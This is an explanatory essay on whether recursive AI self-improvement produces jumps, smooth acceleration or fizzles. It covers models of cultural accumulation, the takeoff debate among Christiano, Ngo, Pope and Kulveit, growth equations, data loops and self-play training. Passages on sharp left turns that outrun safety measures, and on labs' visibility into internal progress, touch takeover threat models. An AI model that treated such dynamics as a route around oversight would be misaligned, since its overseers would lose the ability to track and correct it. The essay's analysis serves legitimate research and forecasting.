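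Now suppose knowledge also helps people find more of it, so that each generation adds an extra amount *gK*. The next generation then has (*s* + *g*)*K* + *i*. Knowledge still has a ceiling of *i*/(1 − *s* − *g*) if *s* + *g* is below 1, but it has no ceiling if the sum is above 1. The table starts from no knowledge, with *i* = 10 and *g* = 0.05.

| Share kept (*s*) | *s* + *g* | After 50 generations | After 100 | After 200 | Long run |
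|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 185 | 199 | 200 | Ceiling of 200 |
| 0.94 | 0.99 | 395 | 634 | 866 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
| 0.95 | 1.00 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | Steady growth |
| 0.96 | 1.01 | 645 | 1,705 | 6,316 | Exponential growth |
| 0.99 | 1.04 | 1,527 | 12,376 | 637,437 | Exponential growth |

A society that keeps 94 per cent of its knowledge from each generation to the next will eventually stagnate, while one that keeps 96 per cent never will. Yet after 50 generations, or more than a thousand years at human speed, the second has only about 1.6 times as much knowledge as the first. Crossing the threshold changes the long-run outcome, but people living through it might not notice. If each generation took three months, 50 generations would pass in twelve and a half years.

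Like the ratchet model, Henrich's published model sets a loss from imperfect copying against a gain, but it follows one craft at a time. The loss α for a given craft stays the same however skilled people become, so skill either keeps rising or keeps falling, depending on the number of learners. In the ratchet model, people lose a share of everything they know, so losses grow with the stock of knowledge and put a ceiling on it. Henrich's model instead limits how difficult a craft a group of a given size can sustain, because harder crafts have a larger α.

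Both models leave out the time it takes to learn. Mesoudi (2011) points out in *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* that the more a culture knows, the longer each newcomer takes to catch up. In the ratchet model, that would make *s* and *g* fall as knowledge grows, and a society that had passed the threshold could slow down again.

The models may also help explain why so few species began to accumulate culture. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* reports simulations in which social learning is already widespread, and large brains and social learning then evolve under a wide range of conditions if copying is more than about 85 per cent accurate. If most animals learn alone at first, which is more plausible, accuracy has to be close to 100 per cent. Biologists call this kind of obstacle a fitness valley, because animals would have to become worse off before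 they could benefit. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, the introduction to a journal issue on the subject, describes work by Denton and colleagues that finds several such barriers.

### The dispute over what follows for AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky infers from human evolution that a small change in how a mind works can sometimes greatly increase what it can do, and that AI developers may come upon such a change. Natural selection has no foresight and works by small changes, yet it turned apes into humans who can do physics by roughly tripling brain size and, as far as anyone knows, making few changes to the brain's design. On this view, general reasoning matters more than culture. The view has some force, since a chimpanzee in a library would learn nothing from the books. Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the comparison between human evolution and AI at length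 in 2021.

Paul Christiano argues in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), as AI Impacts does, that evolution was not selecting for what humans turned out to excel at. A chimpanzee's survival depends very little on the abilities that science needs. Passing on knowledge greatly benefits the group but hardly benefits the individual who does it, and selection acts mainly on individuals. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at culture could therefore go unused for millions of years. Once selection began to favor those abilities, they could improve quickly.

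AI developers, by contrast, always select for usefulness. Someone breeding apes as laboratory assistants would keep every animal that was slightly better at the job, and would have useful assistants long before having one that could run the laboratory. Christiano therefore expects the usefulness of AI to rise fairly smoothly, though abilities nobody selects for may still improve suddenly.

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo found this reply plausible but "far from fully convincing". The reply relies on two claims. One is that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, which Ngo considered 50 per cent likely. The other is that developers will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems, which he considered 30 per cent likely. If the claims are independent, these estimates give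 a 15 per cent chance that both are true, though Ngo stressed that the numbers are very rough.

Ngo doubts the first claim because there are other possible explanations for why other animals have so little culture. Ngo gives a 45 per cent probability to Christiano's explanation, that evolution wasn't selecting for it, and 40 per cent to the possibility that culture isn't much use to an animal until its other abilities are nearly human. This might be because skills are lost through copying errors. If each learner has a 90 per cent chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill survives about ten rounds of copying on average, but at 95 per cent it survives about twenty. Ngo gives the remaining 15 per cent to the possibility that cultural skills are too complex for less capable animals to acquire. If either of the last two explanations is right, culture takes off only when other abilities are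 in place, and something similar could happen in AI even if developers selected for the right thing all along.

The doubt about developers arises because AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after an influential book criticised an early kind. Ngo also suspects that no one unfamiliar with cultural learning would have predicted how much chimpanzees could gain from it. If developers overlook something for years while their computing power grows, an overhang may build up, and the eventual discovery may bring a larger jump than an earlier one would have. The rarity of jumps in AI Impacts' record reassures Ngo only somewhat, because engineers understand the details of a bridge or an aircraft, whereas an automatic training process sets most of the details of a neural network.

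Ngo's second claim sets a higher standard than Christiano's argument requires, because developers can miss many good ideas and still make steady progress, provided that they keep choosing the more useful system. As Ngo acknowledges, people can also fill in for whatever an AI system does badly, so a half-finished ability can already be worth money, whereas an animal has to survive on its own. Developers can also cross a fitness valley on purpose. Language is useless to the first speaker if nobody else understands it, but a company that controls every copy of its model can teach them all the same notation at once. Ngo's worry is strongest for ideas that nobody is looking for. Developers are already working on accumulation by giving models notes and memory, but they could still be missing a much better way to do it.

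Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, attributes the human leap to getting past one bottleneck, which was how little each generation could pass on of what it learned. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023) argues that almost everything animals learned was lost when they died. (A "sharp left turn" is a sudden leap in an AI's abilities that safety measures fail to keep up with.) If a brain updates itself twice a second over a 20-year generation, it makes about 1.2 billion updates, but only a slight change in the species' genes carries over. Pope estimates that once humans could pass on even one ten-thousandth of what they learned, culture moved about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. On this account, the leap could have happened even if individual brains improved smoothly throughout.

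Pope sees no comparable waste in AI training. Developers spend most of their computing power on a single large model, instead of training millions of small ones and deleting them. They usually start each new model from scratch, but with far more computing power each time. If each model takes ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier ones together took only about 11 per cent as much as the newest, so even perfect reuse of that work would save little. Pope still thinks a fast takeoff is possible, either because AI speeds up AI research or because AI systems gather their own training data, but expects a smaller relative jump than culture gave humans.

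Jan Kulveit, also an AI researcher, challenges this account most directly in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*. Kulveit points out that animals had ways around the bottleneck long before humans did. Parents teach their young, and beavers leave dams to theirs. In two regions of the monkey brain, about 10 per cent of neurons fire both when the monkey does something and when it sees another do it, which could make imitation easier. If passing on more knowledge was so valuable, it is odd that animals made so little use of these ways of passing it on.

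Kulveit suggests that culture was a new kind of search. Once ideas spread from brain to brain faster than they died out, they began to evolve on their own, much faster than genes, which led to fire, symbolic language and trade. In that case, the missing piece may have been small and specific. Kulveit imagines a world in which repeating the right 128 bits gives an ancestor magical powers. The ancestor can already remember and repeat that much and lacks only the right string, so whoever stumbles on it makes a sudden leap. In the comments, one reader objected that without symbolic language, animals could not pass on much general knowledge about the world. Kulveit replied that language is exactly the kind of invention that could arrive suddenly.

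Pope's conclusion depends on knowing what caused the human leap, and Kulveit has shown that the cause is still uncertain. Pope's argument therefore can't rule out a leap in AI, though the uncertainty doesn't make one likely.

### What the comparison can and cannot establish

The human case shows that accumulated culture can transform what a species can do while individual brains hardly change. Nobody thinks brains improved enough in the last 12,000 years to explain the difference between a camp of hunters and a modern city.

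The human case cannot show how likely a jump is, because it is the only case. Only a species that developed science would ask how minds develop, so anyone who asks will find a successful leap in their own past, however unlikely such leaps are. It also can't show how fast a jump in AI would be, because 300,000 years is a short time for evolution but a very long time for software development.

AI also starts from a different position than early humans, who had almost no stored knowledge and little skill in using it. Each lack made the other harder to overcome. Language models are trained on human writing, so they already have much of the benefit that culture brought to humans. Any further jump from accumulation would have to come from new knowledge that AI systems produce, and would depend on how much of it they keep.

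Pope and Kulveit disagree about how much of what AI systems learn is currently lost. Pope considers the computing power used in training and finds little waste. Kulveit points out that when GPT-4 is taught something new in one conversation, it doesn't retain it in the next. If most of what AI systems learn during use is lost this way, AI has its own transmission bottleneck, and removing it might change the rate of progress much as it did for humans.

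## When a feedback loop gives a jump, a smooth acceleration or a fizzle

If AI systems kept most of what they learned while in use, each round of work would start from a larger store of results. Whether progress then jumped, accelerated smoothly or fizzled would depend on how much those results sped up the next round and how long each round took. The existence of a feedback loop is therefore not enough to predict the outcome. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point about AI research, where a model that does better on general tasks may not help with the tasks that hold research back, and more research may not produce a better model.

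### The growth equation

One equation covers the main possibilities:

d*A*/d*t* = *k* · *A*^*p*

Here *A* is the level AI has reached, *t* is time, and d*A*/d*t* is the rate at which the level is rising. The constant *k* reflects outside inputs such as staff and computing power, which the equation holds fixed. The exponent *p* (no longer a probability) sets how much the level affects the rate. At *p* = 0, the level has no effect, and *A* rises by the same amount every year. At *p* = 1, doubling the level doubles the rate, so *A* always takes the same time to double.

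To double a second time, *A* has to rise twice as far, but it rises 2^*p* times as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1 − *p*) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, *A* reaches later levels after the following numbers of months.

| Doublings | Level compared with the start | *p* = 0.7 | *p* = 1 | *p* = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 12 | 12 | 12 |
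| 5 | 32 times | 95 | 60 | 41 |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 363 | 120 | 56 |
| 20 | About a million times | 3,271 | 240 | 63 |

With *p* = 0.7, the second doubling takes almost 15 months and the tenth takes 78. Progress never stops, but it fizzles in that percentage growth keeps falling. With *p* = 1.3, each doubling takes 19 per cent less time than the last, and the sum 12 + 9.7 + 7.9 + … stays below 64 months for any number of doublings. In the equation, *A* reaches infinity at about 64 months, which mathematicians call a singularity. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. Researchers who use such equations usually think the equations describe part of the growth and fail before the singularity.

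Even the explosive curve is smooth. Someone who timed the first three doublings at 12, 9.7 and 7.9 months could predict all the later ones and the date of the limit.

### Loop strength

Loop strength is the percentage by which the rate of improvement rises when the level rises by 1 per cent. In the growth equation it is *p*. Economists call this kind of quantity an elasticity.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calculates the strength of the AI research loop from its separate links. Suppose that a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency makes a model 0.5 per cent more capable, and that a 1 per cent gain in capability speeds up the discovery of new algorithms by 0.8 per cent. The 1 per cent gain in efficiency then speeds up discovery by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 per cent. The strengths multiply because each link passes on only a proportion of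 the gain that reaches it, so a single link of zero strength breaks the loop.

Better algorithms also affect discovery directly. They may give researchers something to build on, or they may leave only harder ideas to find. Suppose the direct effect is 0.5. This effect and the chain through the model both act on the rate of discovery, so their strengths add up to 0.9. If the link from models to discovery then rose from 0.8 to 1.2, the total would be 1.1.

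The difference between 0.9 and 1.1 matters because percentage growth is the rate divided by the level. When the level rises by 1 per cent, percentage growth falls if the rate rises by only 0.9 per cent and increases if the rate rises by 1.1 per cent. In the second case, acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that progress keeps speeding up with no extra staff or computing power. The ratchet model of human culture had an easier threshold, since knowledge there grew exponentially at best, which corresponds to a loop strength of one. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the direct effect alone is well below one, so steady progress has required more and more research.

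In other loops, a better model earns more revenue, which buys chips and data for the next one. One can't simply add the loops' strengths when several stocks build up together, but *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar condition. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. In one of the paper's simulations, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years.

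The outcome depends heavily on what kind of improvement the loop produces. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes AI that can do more kinds of research task from AI that does the same tasks with less computing power. A model that treats the two as interchangeable implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, a leading AI researcher. If that is wrong, a loop that only reduces the computing power AI needs could produce a vast number of copies that still can't do some of the research.

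The strength of a feedback loop can also change as progress continues. Suppose training a model has two stages costing $50 million each, and AI can improve only the second. A tenfold saving there cuts the total from $100 million to $55 million, but another tenfold saving cuts it only to $50.5 million. Cunningham and colleagues consider such uneven help very likely and expect it to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the part AI helps less holds it back. Progress also slows when a method nears its limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

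The choice of scale also affects loop strength, so Lewis's objection about measuring capability is stronger here than it was for sudden breaks. If we replace *A* with its logarithm, exponential growth becomes a straight line and a loop strength of one becomes zero. Cunningham and colleagues partly avoid the problem by defining *A* as the efficiency of algorithms, so doubling *A* means reaching the same capability with half the computing power.

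### Why real loops climb in steps

The growth equation assumes that every improvement feeds back at once. But a new model can't help build its successor until it exists, so AI development happens in rounds. Ord compares this to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to return to the microphone, and the volume rises in steps of that length. The steps are often too short to hear. In AI, the length of a step, called the loop's generation time, can be months or years, and a chart of ability looks like a staircase.

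If every round of improvement takes the same time, a singularity is impossible, because only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount of ability. Growth can still be faster than exponential. If each round takes six months and the rounds multiply ability by 2, then 4, then 8 and so on, then after ten rounds, or five years, ability has grown by a factor of 2⁵⁵, or about 36 million billion.

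A singularity requires infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite time, so the rounds must shorten fast enough. If the first round takes 12 months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, all the rounds together take 120 months. If instead the second round takes half as long as the first, the third a third as long as the first, and so on, the total time grows without limit. Yet this second loop completes its first 100 rounds in 62 months, while the first loop takes almost 120, and the second stays ahead for more than 12,000 rounds.

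Ord's singularity theorem gives the exact condition. Let *T*ₙ be the length of round *n* and Δ*A*ₙ the amount it adds to *A*. There is a singularity if and only if

Σ*T*ₙ is finite and Σ Δ*A*ₙ is infinite.

Enormous gains per round can't make up for rounds that shorten too slowly, but a constant gain of one point per round is enough if the rounds shorten fast enough. Ord's example is a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers keep doubling the speed of the computers they run on. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. This is the case *p* = 2 in the growth equation.

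Ord considers it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI agent can redesign its own harness in seconds, but it would soon run out of improvements if the underlying model stayed the same. Better pretraining takes months, and a new generation of chipmaking machines can take decades. Ord finds it plausible that growth would start out exponential at the pace of human research, then speed up as AI shortened the generation times. Once they could get no shorter, growth would be exponential again, but much faster, until ability approached some ceiling. That ceiling might be well below the limits of intelligence, for example if the training data lacked information about some subjects.

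Growth that is faster than exponential but has no singularity is rare in continuous equations. It requires a growth rate in a narrow range, such as one proportional to *A* log *A*. This kind of growth is the default in a process that goes in rounds.

Early data on a feedback loop is hard to interpret. If ability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after, the usual equation would suggest a coming singularity, but that pattern could continue for ever without one. A measured loop strength above one is some evidence of an explosion, but slower growth later could cancel it. Measures of ability can also mislead. An AI that never failed at the kinds of task METR sets would have an infinite time horizon, even if it couldn't learn on the job or do anything creative.

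In July 2026 Ord told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, but Ord doesn't take this to mean that self-improvement is safe. If AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring as much progress as humans alone would make in a decade.

Model training is a real example of how generation time affects a loop. In 2025, training a leading model took about three months. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software* (2025) estimates, very roughly, that after AI fully automates AI research, software efficiency would have to double five times for the pace of progress to double, if training took no time. That corresponds to *p* = 1.2. Developers could use one more doubling to train equally good models in half the time. The pace of progress would then double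 after six doublings instead of five, and *p* would fall to about 1.17, so progress would still accelerate, but a little more slowly.

This calculation assumes that training gets shorter as research speeds up. Forethought's simulations suggest that if AI took over research suddenly, while training still took one to three months, the explosion would take two to three times as long as it would without retraining. Retraining would therefore slow an explosion that starts suddenly more than one that starts gradually.

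### What outsiders see of the staircase

People outside an AI company see its progress only when it releases or describes a model. Suppose that ability inside the company follows the explosive curve with *p* = 1.3, and that the public sees one new model a year. The first model has twice the starting ability, and the next four improve on their predecessors by factors of 2.4, 3.3, 6.5 and 107. The last gain took one year, but would have taken two and a half at the previous year's pace. It would therefore count as a discontinuity of a year and a half for an observer who expected that pace to continue, but not for one who had fitted the right curve.

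Acceleration gives less warning when each model brings a larger gain than when models arrive more often. If each model improves on the last by the same factor but arrives sooner, people can see the acceleration from the release dates alone. If releases stay regular while the gains grow, people learn the size of each gain only when the model arrives. Ord worries that very large jumps would leave society no chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems.

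In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from Anthropic's chart that Anthropic's score on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from about 153 to about 161, a gain that used to take roughly six months. AI Impacts' method subtracts the two months that passed, which leaves a discontinuity of about four months. Even if the jump was real, it needn't have come from a feedback loop, because Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, not help from AI. Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days later, was back on the old trend.

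Some steps happen inside the company, where outsiders can't see them. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on a report the company published in August 2026, an unreleased Anthropic model scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well AI can substitute for its researchers, compared with 54.8 per cent for Mythos Preview and 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the world can't see what happens inside the labs. It proposes to track how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. It doesn't propose to track generation time, which Ord suggests governments should require companies to report.

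### A boundary that is not a level of intelligence

It is tempting to assume that a loop takes off when AI reaches a certain level of intelligence. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, argues that the transition depends on the whole research process. The idea resembles the reproduction number of a disease, which spreads if each patient infects more than one other person on average. For AI research, Burtsev defines

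reproduction number = χ*a*/σ.

Here *a* is how much a gain in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the share of that benefit that survives testing, review and training to reach the next system, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. The effects of a small improvement grow from cycle to cycle when the expression is above one and fade when it is below one.

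Suppose that *a* = 3, χ = 0.5 and σ = 2. The reproduction number is 0.75, so improvements fade. The company can cross the boundary of 1 without a cleverer model by speeding up its testing. If 80 per cent of the potential benefit then gets through (χ = 0.8), the reproduction number rises to 1.2.

If *A* is the factor by which AI has cut the cost of a fixed set of research tasks, and improvements feed back immediately, the loop strength is 1 + χ*a* − σ. This exceeds one exactly when the reproduction number does, so the result agrees with the condition on loop strength. In the example, the loop strength rises from 0.5 to 1.4.

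In the simplest version of the model, extra staff or computing power speeds up progress but leaves the reproduction number unchanged, because researchers also use up the easier ideas faster. Fast progress is therefore not proof that a loop is amplifying itself. A loop just above the boundary does amplify improvements, but so slowly that it looks like ordinary progress. Cycle length also limits the speed. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a six-month cycle, the effect of a small improvement takes at least 1.9 years to double, no matter how many researchers work on it.

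Several companies together can have a reproduction number above 1 even if each would be below 1 alone. For example, if two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's published results, tools and former staff, the number for the pair is 1.1.

Burtsev simulated five cases that differ only in *a*. All start from the same capability, and χ rises as AI improves. In the simulations, AGI lies halfway to the limit of the current research approach, and superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) lies 80 per cent of the way.

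| Potential gain (*a*) | Reproduction number | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Zero | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | Always below one | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | Above one for a while | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | Above one from the start | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | Above one from the start | 4.5 | 0.45 |

The dates are not forecasts, because Burtsev set the case without feedback to reach AGI in 2050, roughly in line with some expert surveys, and nobody has yet measured *a*. The differences between the rows are more informative. Feedback that never crosses the boundary still shortens the second interval by 19 years. With *a* = 3, the reproduction number falls back below one well before AGI, but the lead gained while it was above one remains.

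In the three cases where the reproduction number exceeds one, it eventually falls below one because ideas get harder to find near the limit of the current approach. A scientific breakthrough could move that limit and immediately raise the number. Progress might then come in several bursts, each lasting until researchers use up the new ideas.

### Three routes to a visible jump

Cumulative learning could cause a visible jump if a feedback loop's strength crossed the threshold, if adding a missing piece released an overhang, or if models improved greatly between releases.

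Crossing the threshold does not by itself cause a discontinuity. If a company's loop strength went from 0.9 to 1.3 overnight, its AI would be no more capable the next morning, but progress would then follow a different path, which could soon become very steep. Even then, no single advance would have suddenly raised capability far above the trend.

Releasing an overhang can cause a true discontinuity because the value builds up before it shows in the measure. Suppose an unused stock of data is worth 30 points on an index that normally rises 10 points a year. If a new method releases all of it in a day, the index jumps by three years' worth of normal progress. If developers need three years to work through the stock, the index rises 20 points a year during that time, which is only a temporary change of rate. A breakthrough of the kind Burtsev describes also raises the rate of progress by making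 further research more productive.

Reinforcement learning may have released an overhang in language models, since GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but very different scores. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, also lists about the same loss for o1, which OpenAI released between the two, and a score 15.5 points above GPT-4o's. Pretraining may already have given GPT-4o knowledge that it couldn't use well, and training o1 to reason at length may have made that knowledge usable. We can't tell from the scores whether the later training released old ability or taught new skills.

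Even if the gain from GPT-4o to o1 came from an overhang, it was modest. Anthropic's models were gaining about 15 points a year before Mythos Preview, and at that pace the difference between GPT-4o and o1 is about a year of progress. Those two models came out about seven months apart, so the discontinuity was roughly five months. Anthropic's models suggest that the gains from an overhang can also arrive gradually. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

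A large step between releases counts as a discontinuity only if progress sped up in between. If a company kept its old pace and released nothing for three years, its next release would show three years of progress, but the discontinuity would be zero because three years had passed. If it tripled its pace and released nothing for one year, the public would see three years of progress after one year, a discontinuity of two years. The company's staff, who tested the models every week, would have seen faster progress but no jump.

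## Data: when use of a system produces the material to improve it

The most familiar way for a system to build on its own results is through data. A navigation app learns from its drivers' phones where traffic is slow. More drivers improve its predictions, which attracts still more drivers. A language model could go through the same loop if its developer trained the next model on records of how people used the current one, and the next model was good enough to attract more use.

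Language models can also produce training data without any users. A model may try a programming problem many times while a checking program, called a verifier, runs the code and marks each attempt right or wrong. The developer then trains the model on the marked attempts. When suitable problems don't exist, companies build practice environments, which are simulated workplaces, such as a copy of an accounting program, with tasks and a verifier for each task.

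User data shows what people want from AI, but often not whether the result was any good. Marking a model's attempts does show how good they were, but it only works in subjects where a program can do the marking. Practice environments make marking possible for more kinds of work, but they cost money to build.

### Why more data helps less and less

In *A Model of the Data Economy*, Farboodi and Veldkamp (2026) study firms whose sales produce data. In their model, data helps a firm predict things such as demand. Better predictions lead to better products, more production and so more data. They measure a firm's knowledge by the precision of its prediction, which is one divided by the average squared error. Every observation of the same quality adds the same amount of precision.

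Equal gains in precision do not bring equal reductions in error. Suppose that a prediction from a single observation would have an average squared error of 100, and that events nobody can foresee add 1 more. With *n* observations, the total is

100/*n* + 1.

| Observations | Error that data can remove | Total error | Reduction per extra observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 11 | |
| 100 | 1 | 2 | 0.1 |
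| 1,000 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.001 |

On average, each observation from the 11th to the 100th is worth a hundred times as much as each one from the 101st to the 1,000th. No amount of data brings the total below 1.

Old data also loses value as the world changes. Suppose demand drifts enough each month to add 0.1 to the squared error of last month's estimate. For a firm with 10 observations, the removable error rises from 10 to 10.1, which reduces the estimate's precision by about 1 per cent. For a firm with 1,000 observations, it rises from 0.1 to 0.2, which halves the precision, as if the firm had deleted 500 observations.

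While data is scarce, the loop can be stronger than these effects. Farboodi and Veldkamp show that a new firm among established ones may gain data faster the more it already has, until diminishing returns take over. Its growth then follows an S-shaped curve, and the steep middle could look like a jump to anyone who extrapolated from the slow start. A firm can also get stuck at the start, because with little data it makes poor products, sells few of them and so collects little data. In other versions of the model, including one in which all firms grow together, returns diminish from the beginning.

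Growth can continue indefinitely if firms use data for research. Each improvement then adds to the last instead of only making a prediction more accurate, so the minimum prediction error no longer limits quality. Farboodi and Veldkamp therefore want statisticians to measure research data separately. The same distinction matters in AI, where records of customers' questions may make a model better at answering similar questions, while records of experiments may lead to better training methods.

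*A Theory of the Value of Data in Prediction* (Colla Rizzi, 2025) offers a second model, in which data and algorithms reinforce each other when a firm has little of either but become substitutes once it has a lot of one. A better algorithm is then worth less to a firm that already has plenty of data. That would make the jump from an overhang of data smaller, unless no earlier program could use the data at all.

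Bhutani, Ordoñez and Veldkamp (2026), in *The Missing Value of Data*, estimate that the value of data missing from official statistics has stayed at about 1.5 per cent of GDP for two decades. Farboodi and Veldkamp estimate a higher share, 3 to 6 per cent. A runaway loop would not produce a stable share, but the 1.5 per cent estimate relies on how well firms forecast their revenue, so it is weak evidence about data for training AI.

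Cunningham and colleagues include a data loop that runs through revenue. With invented numbers, if a 1 per cent gain in capability raised revenue and data by 1.5 per cent, and 1 per cent more data raised capability by 0.1 per cent, the loop's strength would be 0.15. That is far too weak to sustain acceleration alone, but it would add to the other loops. Researchers disagree about how data affects capability. Some expect a shortage of good data to slow AI progress, while others argue that better algorithms help mostly by getting more out of the same data.

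### A data loop that ran fast

The best example of a fast data loop comes from the board game Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. AlphaGo had learned partly from human experts' games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and made random moves at first.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, explains how AlphaGo Zero improved. A neural network takes a board position as input, suggests moves and estimates who will win. A search then explores what could follow from those moves, and usually finds a better move than the network's first suggestion. Training moves the network's suggestions closer to the search's choices, and its estimates closer to the games' results, so the next search starts from better suggestions.

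AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0. A larger version trained for 40 days on 29 million games and reached a rating of 5,185, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Without searching ahead, its network was rated only 3,055. The network can learn from the search as long as the search plays better than the network alone.

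The learning was fast but smooth. Silver and colleagues report steady learning throughout the three-day run, and the ratings of the programs that DeepMind showed the public did not jump at this point either. The AlphaGo that beat the European champion in October 2015 was rated 3,144, the one that beat Lee 3,739, and the one that beat top professionals online in January 2017 4,858. The rating rose by between 110 and 120 points a month in both intervals. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described later in 2017, added 327 points.

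DeepMind then applied nearly the same method, called AlphaZero, to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate games and 64 to train the networks.

| Game | Games played in training | Training time | Time to overtake an earlier leading program |
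|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 4 hours (Stockfish) |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Under 2 hours (Elmo) |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 8 hours (the AlphaGo that beat Lee) |

AlphaZero also had a shorter delay between updating a network and using it to generate games. In AlphaGo Zero, a new network began to generate games only after it had beaten the best earlier one in 55 per cent of test games. AlphaZero skipped this test and updated a single network continually.

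DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the gains did not transfer between games. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

Games have exact rules, trials that take almost no time, and definite results. AlphaZero had the rules, so its search could work out the exact position after any move. In chess it played about 1,360 games a second, and the rules determined the result of each. Self-play also supplies an opponent that improves along with the learner, so practice never becomes far too easy or too hard.

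Most work lacks both explicit rules and fast trials. For example, nobody can write down the rules that determine whether a restaurant will succeed, and even a short trial of a new menu takes time. If each trial took a day and a company ran 10,000 at once, 44 million trials would take 12 years.

### Practice for language models

Programming and mathematics come closest to games, because a verifier can run code or compare an answer with the known solution. In one common method, the model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and training favours whatever the better attempts did. The Chinese company DeepSeek used groups of 64 for its model R1. If all 64 attempts fail, or all succeed, there are no better attempts to favour. All 64 fail in 53 per cent of groups if the model succeeds 1 per cent of the time, but in only about one group in 850 if it succeeds 10 per cent of the time. If it succeeds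 99 per cent of the time, all 64 succeed in 53 per cent of groups. Tasks therefore become less useful for training as the model masters them, and a model that keeps improving needs a supply of harder ones.

When an AI agent types commands into a computer, it gets back error messages, test results and files. *ECHO* (2026) describes a method that also trains the model to predict these responses, so the model learns how the computer behaves even from failed attempts.

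Training after the first stage can produce large gains, as the gap between GPT-4o and o3 suggests. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, credit major gains in the second half of 2025 to more computing power for reinforcement learning. This shows that models improve with practice, but not that the loop sustains itself, because the extra computing power came from outside it.

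Practice can also help with tasks the model never practised. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) built a collection of more than 360 game tasks for language models, with the boards drawn in text characters. They found that reasoning gains from playing games can transfer to other tasks better than gains from mathematics or code. If this holds for larger models, language models may avoid the limit of AlphaZero, which needed a separate network for each game.

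Demand for new tasks has created a market for them. Epoch AI interviewed 18 people at AI companies and at startups that build environments, and concluded that creating environments and tasks had become a key bottleneck. The first tasks were in mathematics and coding, but companies increasingly want tasks based on office work, such as filing reports, editing spreadsheets and using the sales software Salesforce.

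Estimates of what AI companies spend on training environments vary widely. TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley bets big on 'environments' to train AI agents* cites a report that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, puts Anthropic's actual spending at tens of millions of dollars a year and projects three- to fivefold growth into 2026, which would still be less than $1 billion. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), the six largest Chinese AI companies spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, but that figure covers much more than environments.

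Practice also costs money. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes that each attempt at a task will soon use about 500,000 tokens, or pieces of text, at $15 per million, which comes to $7.50. A group of 64 attempts then costs $480, and using the task in five training runs costs $2,400. At that price, as many attempts as AlphaZero played games of chess would cost $330 million. Mechanize sells environments, so it has an interest in showing that good tasks are worth paying for.

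The pace of this loop depends on who writes the tasks. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) reports that Mechanize describes each environment as a week's work for one engineer, who finds something that a leading model does badly and builds practice tasks to correct it. If people have to do this for every weakness, progress can go no faster than they can write tasks.

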